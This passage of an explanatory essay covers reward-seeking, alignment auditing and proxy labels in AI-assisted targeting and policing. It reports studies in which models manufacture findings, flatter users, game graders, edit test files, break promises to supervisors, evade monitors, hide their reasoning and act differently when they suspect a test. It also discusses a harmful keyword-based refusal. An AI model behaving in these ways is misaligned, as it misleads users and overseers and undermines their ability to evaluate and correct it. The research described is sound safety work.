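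Developers can avoid part of this problem by planting the misconduct themselves. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models, some of which had secret instructions to behave in a particular way. The researchers had written those instructions, so they knew the right answers. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for its results on models with planted behaviours. Neither reward worked, because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

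An auditor trained only on targets with hidden behaviours is not penalised for always reporting one. Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, but they found that they also had to include targets with no hidden behaviour. With half of the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding them and 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Planted behaviours may still be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so results on planted behaviours cannot settle how well the auditor would find accidental ones.

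Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. *A Science of Scheming* summarises Apollo Research's checks on new models before their release. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which had only three days with the model, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Developers also need to know how Astra behaves when it does not suspect a test.

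### Approval

Developers usually want a model to give good answers, but what they can collect is approval. For a reward model, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second system to give the preferred answer a higher score r. A standard version assumes that

P(grader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that a grader will prefer A about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for quality, so if graders prefer confident or flattering answers, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score those answers highly. A language model trained on the scores will then produce more such answers.

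OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update.

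For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, developers can replace human approval with automatic tests. But a program can pass the tests without doing what its user wanted. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with small loopholes, in which models learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct or behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed the same or rose while the shortcut spread.

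Developers can add a monitor that looks for shortcuts and penalises them, but its mistakes become part of the label. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) found that penalties from a monitor with systematic errors can teach a model to exploit the reward in ways the monitor misses. Leaving flagged examples out of the training data did not prevent the unintended behaviour either. Cloud instead confined what the model learned from flagged examples to a separate set of parameters, then removed those parameters. Because the monitor did not affect the reward, the model did not learn to evade it. The method reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

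### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model may go beyond absorbing a grader's preferences and start working out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

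In the simplest version, they used two ways of writing the same Python code, list comprehensions and for-loops. The test has three steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals stating that its grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

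The grader gap is the rate in the first copy minus the rate in the second. If the first uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's because a model that learned only that its grader liked comprehensions might reasonably infer that users liked them too. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

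The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), first checks the method on models trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in the other three sets of tasks. The researchers think their training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

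They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions. The gap changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The growth in the grader's favour was clear in some sets and uncertain in others.

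In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
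|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing documents that favoured finishing. So the main effect of the documents was to make it more honest, and this happened only when they described honesty as the way to please the grader. A developer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

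The method also distinguished models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing programming tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 without this training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

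Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler, and OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task would be graded also increased during o3's training. But reading the reasoning can miss cases. In tests designed to tempt two versions of o3, the models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, perhaps because its training differed from o3's. The replication may also have failed to instil the beliefs. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and warn that a null result on a new model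 would be hard to interpret.

### Why varied training may not help

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to add training cases in which the right and wrong rules lead to different behaviour. This works poorly against reward-seeking because the grader assigns the reward in every case, so a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward is never penalised for acting on that guess.

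More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across kinds of task. A model can practise a trick that works for only one kind 1,000 times if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful for every kind of task, so the model can practise it 10,000 times in either case.

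The same reasoning applies to desirable general habits, such as checking one's work, so variety does not have to produce reward-seeking. Whether it does depends largely on whether guessing what the grader will reward earns a higher score than doing the task directly, and on how well practice on one task carries over to others. But a developer who adds variety to remove one kind of proxy may strengthen another, and ordinary performance scores would not reveal it.

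### What developers can do that states cannot

The o3 experiment answers a question that philosophers of statistical evidence could only ask. Enoch and colleagues asked whether officials would still have believed someone guilty if that person had been innocent. Højmark and colleagues could change one belief in a copy of a model, give it the same task and see what it did. An army can't run this kind of test on a person, for example by giving a man a different brother and seeing whether he still joins an attack.

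Developers can also intervene on a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers, using probes, found that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently according to how easy they were to exploit. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This intervention is better evidence than a probe's score alone because it shows the model was using the information.

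Reruns have limits because training on invented documents slightly changes the model, which may have unintended side effects. A state also has an advantage over a developer, since a witness can see a man plant a bomb, while researchers still disagree about what would count as a model believing something and intending to mislead.

The harm done by each kind of error also differs. If wrongly answering a request would be 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, a company that wants to minimise harm should refuse whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If wrongly striking a target would be 99 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, a strike would need a 99% chance that the target is lawful. Most users who are wrongly refused by a filter can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But some cannot wait, such as a parent asking about pills a child has just swallowed, and a refusal based on the word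 "overdose" could do serious harm.

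## Ways to tie the label back to conduct

An agency that wants to keep its classifier can replace the label with one closer to the legal test. The other repairs test the label without changing it, restrict how officials may use the score, or eliminate the score. Most of these repairs cost more than the systems they would fix, and few are backed by much evidence.

### One label for each element

The Red Cross test for direct participation has three criteria, so developers could record three labels for each person instead of one. They would record a date and the evidence for each label, and leave it marked as missing if there was no evidence.

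This repair relies on the distinction between legally determinative features and proxy features in Wolf (2025), *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. A legally determinative feature, such as transporting munitions for an armed group, makes someone a lawful target, while a proxy feature, such as changing phones every few months, only tends to occur alongside one.

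Suppose an army holds phone records, addresses and family ties for all 100,000 adults in a district where several bombs have gone off. The table counts a phone's presence near an explosion as an entry for harm, though presence alone doesn't show that the phone's owner caused any.

| What the database holds | People | Harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts, address and family only | 97,000 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
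| Phone near an explosion | 2,600 | Weak entry | Missing | Missing |
| An account of what the person did there | 310 | Entry | Entry | Missing |
| Evidence of which side the act was meant to help | 90 | Entry | Entry | Entry |

At least two of the three criteria are missing for 99,600 people, or 99.6%. The numbers are invented, but real surveillance databases probably have similar gaps, because phone networks record everyone's contacts and movements, while accounts of particular acts come from witnesses, cameras and informants. An entry can also clear someone; for example, a video might show that a man near the explosion was carrying a wounded neighbour.

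Developers have to leave missing data about conduct blank. If they code it as "no", they again treat everyone whose conduct is unknown as innocent during training. If they fill it in with values typical of similar people, as analysts often do with incomplete data, they reintroduce similarity as a proxy for conduct.

Labeling each criterion separately also exposes weak cases. If the evidence makes each of three criteria 80% likely, and the criteria are independent, the chance that a man meets all of them is 51%. A single score would not show which criterion was in doubt.

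The drawback is that the army gets 90 complete files instead of a ranking of 100,000 people, and a commander who has to produce thousands of targets will not welcome this. The best evidence that a closer label helps is still Obermeyer and colleagues' work with hospital records, and an army would have to collect its own equivalent of the diagnoses they used.

Wolf argues that the law already requires some of this work, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers the choice of features as well as the officer's final check. An army should begin by measuring how many of the people its proxies pick out are not lawful targets. A further precaution is feasible, and so required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. The duty to improve is strongest for lists with the highest error rates, because halving the errors on a list of 1,000 names spares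 100 people if a fifth of the names are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is.

Proxies can still be good enough on this account. A uniform is only a proxy for belonging to an army, but it is an excellent one in a conventional war between states. Wolf accepts that where fighters wear no uniform, many weak proxies together may work as well as a strong one. But the army can check this only by comparing the proxies with evidence about the legal test itself, so it needs at least a sample of people labelled on each element of that test.

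### Testing what a model predicts

Coston turns the idea of discriminant validity into a statistical test with four steps:

1. Choose at least one outcome that the model may properly predict and one that it must not.
2. Use held-out data to convert the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome.
3. Measure, for each person, how far each probability was from the truth. This is the loss.
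4. Test whether the loss is reliably higher for the forbidden outcome.

If there are several permitted outcomes, the test ranks the losses within each person, from the best predicted outcome to the worst. With three permitted outcomes and one forbidden one, the forbidden outcome's rank should average 2.5 if the model predicts all four equally well. The model passes only if that average is reliably above 2.5.

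Coston tried this on a model that used law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The forbidden outcomes were gender and race. The model passed for gender, which it predicted no better than chance, but failed for race. Its AUC was 0.89 for whether a student was white, compared with 0.76 for passing the bar exam and 0.63 for first-year grades. Race was the best predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people.

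COMPAS also failed, because Coston could not establish that its scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The result for race was borderline.

The loss depends on how common an outcome is as well as on how well the model predicts it, which weakens the comparison of losses. In the law school data, 93% of the students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average log loss of about 0.25, while giving everyone an even chance of above-median grades produces 0.69. So a model with no information about individual students would appear to predict race better than grades. The AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it supports the finding on race. Its support for the finding on age is less clear, since COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for youth, and only about a fifth of the defendants were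 under 25.

The same weakness can let a bad model pass when the conduct is rare. In the town of 10,000, a score that is identical for everyone would pass, with a loss of about 0.04 on the acts and 0.10 on membership. Its loss on the acts is lower only because fewer people committed them. An agency should therefore measure, for each outcome, how much the model's scores improve on giving everyone the same score.

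Coston treats failing the test as inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to show a difference. A test of SKYNET, with only seven couriers, would nearly always be inconclusive for this reason, even though the forbidden outcome, whether the NSA was already watching the phone, is easy to name. Passing is also limited evidence, since a model may predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of offending. Coston warns against adjusting a model until it passes, which would turn the test into another target.

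Contrast cases allow a simpler check. If investigators have established which of the town's 200 members committed the acts and which did not, the developers can calculate the AUC among members only. A model that has learned nothing except membership will get 0.5, however high its AUC for the whole town. Most of the work is in the investigations, because investigators cannot conclude that a member is a non-fighter just because his file contains no evidence of fighting.

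### Opening an inquiry without closing it

An agency that cannot improve its label can limit how it uses the score. Officials could use the score to decide whom to investigate, but any finding would need enough evidence to support it without the score. If the investigation left a real doubt, the person would keep the protection the law gives them.

This only works if the people who review the flags do more than approve them. Wolf defines the detection rate as the share of mistaken names that a reviewer catches. If 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, a detection rate of 50% leaves 50 people wrongly listed. Reviewers who check only that a suspect is male, as one of Lavender's users described, will catch none of the mistakes about men.

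There is some evidence that reviewers can catch wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had alleged and could compare the score with that.

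Other results are less encouraging. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to forecast defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The participants' forecasts were worse than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study did little better, although they knew their patients.

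None of these studies concerns soldiers, and they measure different things. The hotline staff were correcting arithmetic errors, not a label that stood for the wrong category. Still, the comparison suggests that reviewers need information of their own. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that a human can otherwise become a "passive approver" of what the system recommends.

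An agency could test its reviewers by adding the files of people it knows to be innocent to the queue and counting how many the reviewers clear. It could also have them assess the evidence before they see the score. Both measures take time, though perhaps less than armies suggest. Working 60 hours a week, 100 analysts could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names attributed to Lavender in about six weeks. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use a shortage of time for checking as an excuse when its own choice of method caused the shortage.

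### What the EU has banned

The European Union's AI Act prohibits one kind of proxy. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has barred using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the system relies solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

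The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This is stricter than letting a score open an inquiry, because the facts must be in place before the software can help weigh them.

The word "solely" limits the ban, so a developer who combines a profile with, say, a record of earlier offences can argue that the ban no longer applies. The Act classes police risk scores that do not rely solely on profiling as high-risk, along with systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must meet standards for their data and design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes helping them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*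 (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Until then, few of the Act's other requirements apply to a score that falls just outside the ban.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army built its own version of Lavender, neither the ban nor the postponed duties would apply to it.

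### The call to halt AI target recommendations

Article 36, a British campaign group, wants states to fill that gap. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI to generate, identify or recommend targets until international rules are in place. Under its proposal, those rules would keep AI from being the primary basis for a decision to kill, give people a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, and require states to disclose how they use the systems and what harm results. Human Rights Watch has asked for a similar moratorium.

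The military case for these tools is partly about accuracy, as in the IDF's defence of Lavender. Wolf, who does not advocate unchecked targeting, sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI should produce more false identifications than one without it. If the human method is less accurate, halting the use of these tools could lead to more civilian deaths.

Guyot and Moyes reply that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm already seen in conflicts, where they find more attacks and little human evaluation. The evidence points to more attacks. According to Human Rights Watch, senior American officials credit AI with much of the tempo and scale of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, and Britain has presented its ASGARD targeting system as a way to double the army's lethality. But neither fact shows how often the tools were wrong, and nobody outside the armed forces has the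 records to compare the tools with human analysts working on the same targets.

The argument may depend on how an army uses the time it saves. If software halves the work on each target, analysts can check each name twice as carefully or approve twice as many names. Officials have mostly advertised the second use, but a halt would prevent both.

A narrower rule than a general halt would allow software to detect an act, such as the firing of a rocket, but bar it from recommending people as targets based on association or resemblance. This would be closer to the legal test, but outsiders would find it hard to verify because they would need to see the features and labels. They can more easily establish whether an army uses such a system at all.

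### Whether the UN talks would cover them

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons assigned an expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on a related technology, lethal autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate for a binding treaty, and states will decide the instrument's legal form after it is drafted.

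The talks probably won't cover a tool like Lavender on its own. In September the expert group characterised these weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If an officer approves each name, even in 20 seconds, and a pilot drops the bomb, people have intervened.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the draft wording depends on what a system is capable of. Read literally, it could cover an analytical tool simply because the tool's output may feed an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", and Sari suspects that the new phrase, "operating together", covers more. By contrast, according to a UN transcript, Israel's delegate said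 that similar new wording met several of the delegation's concerns about the "potentially broad scope" of the old version.

The other doubt is whether the rules would cover a weapon that works from a list. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the September report has since replaced, provided that a weapon could still count as autonomous if a human had set the parameters of its targets. That approach would cover a drone that hunted for people on a list without further human input, and the instrument's rules might then apply to how the army compiled the list. The draft also proposed restricting such weapons to military objects, which would avoid the problem of conduct altogether, because a drone that may attack only tanks can select its targets without any assessment of what people have done.

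States could extend the talks to decision support, start a separate process for it, or do neither. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of the three. Governments have the beginnings of a separate forum in the informal exchanges on military AI they held in Geneva in June 2026, but those exchanges were not a negotiation.

### Asking a model to reason about the elements

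A language model could also apply the legal test by reading a person's file, taking the elements one at a time and writing down whether the evidence meets each, instead of producing a score. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to draw on law in roughly this way, and the methods that He and colleagues tested could make the answers more consistent.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks, many of which directly test whether a model can apply a given rule to a short set of facts. One group of tasks concerns when an American federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states. The model receives the parties' home states and the sums claimed, and has to decide whether every plaintiff comes from a different state than every defendant and whether the claims exceed $75,000.

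Models from 2023 already did well on many such tasks, and current ones are far stronger. But the tasks supply the facts, so a perfect result on *LegalBench* would show only that a model can apply legal elements to facts it is given. The agencies in these cases could already do that, but they lacked the facts. For example, an intelligence file does not record whether a man who drove north on Tuesday was carrying ammunition, and a better reasoner cannot recover that from his phone records.

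A written analysis may even hide the gap between label and conduct. Asked whether a commander's doctor meets the three criteria, a model could write that the doctor's frequent calls "indicate support for operations". An officer in a hurry might accept the completed form, whereas a score of 83 might have prompted a question. The text also may not show what produced the conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may mention such hints more often, but an agency would have to test this.

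It can do so by changing the file:

- Remove the only evidence for one element and see whether the model still finds that element met.
- Keep the evidence about the acts and change the man's brother, mosque or home village. The conclusion should stay the same unless the law makes the detail relevant.
- Require a document and date for each element, and have someone open the document.

The first two checks are easy to run and test sensitivity in the philosophers' sense, showing whether a model relied on the evidence it was given. To find out whether that evidence is true, someone has to open the document and perhaps go back to the witness.

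A language model used this way might be most valuable for listing what is missing. If it replies that the file contains nothing about what the man carried, or for whom, an investigator knows what to look for and a commander has a reason to wait.

### Making no prediction

Sometimes the right fix is not to build the model. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, examines eight consequential systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. It finds that its objections, which include mismatched labels and good predictions that lead to bad decisions, apply to all eight and are hard to resolve by changing the design. It concludes that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, instead of critics having to prove that it is.

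The argument concerns predictions about the future, such as whether someone will reoffend, which may be unknowable today. Part of it therefore does not apply to past conduct, such as whether a claimant worked last March, which is a settled fact. This difference strengthens the case against prediction, because an agency can look for the fact, and it would be odd to predict the answer instead of asking the employer.

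*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for deciding whether a task suits prediction before anyone builds a tool for it. Asking them takes little effort, but an agency that has already promised savings or targets has a motive to answer them in the tool's favor, so someone outside the agency should probably ask them.

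Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, would rule out any use of predictions as grounds for punishment or policing. Jorgensen allows predictors that people can control, but Sabera replies that this control is often an illusion, since someone who grows up in a neighbourhood with many arrests is more likely to have friends with records. Sabera would still let governments use the same data to study the causes of crime and design policies against them. For example, a government could use a model that links offending to poor schools to help set its education budget, without labelling any pupil.

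The main reply to these criticisms is that even a weak score like Rotterdam's may spare blameless people an investigation. An agency without a model still has to choose whom to investigate. Tips and caseworkers' hunches are also proxies, and they can't be inspected the way a model's weights can.

A benefits agency can also collect pay records from employers every fortnight, so that it has little left to guess. For offences and attacks, investigators can start with the act and look for whoever carried it out, as detectives did long before anyone scored a population. That approach cannot find people before they act, and it misses acts that nobody reports.
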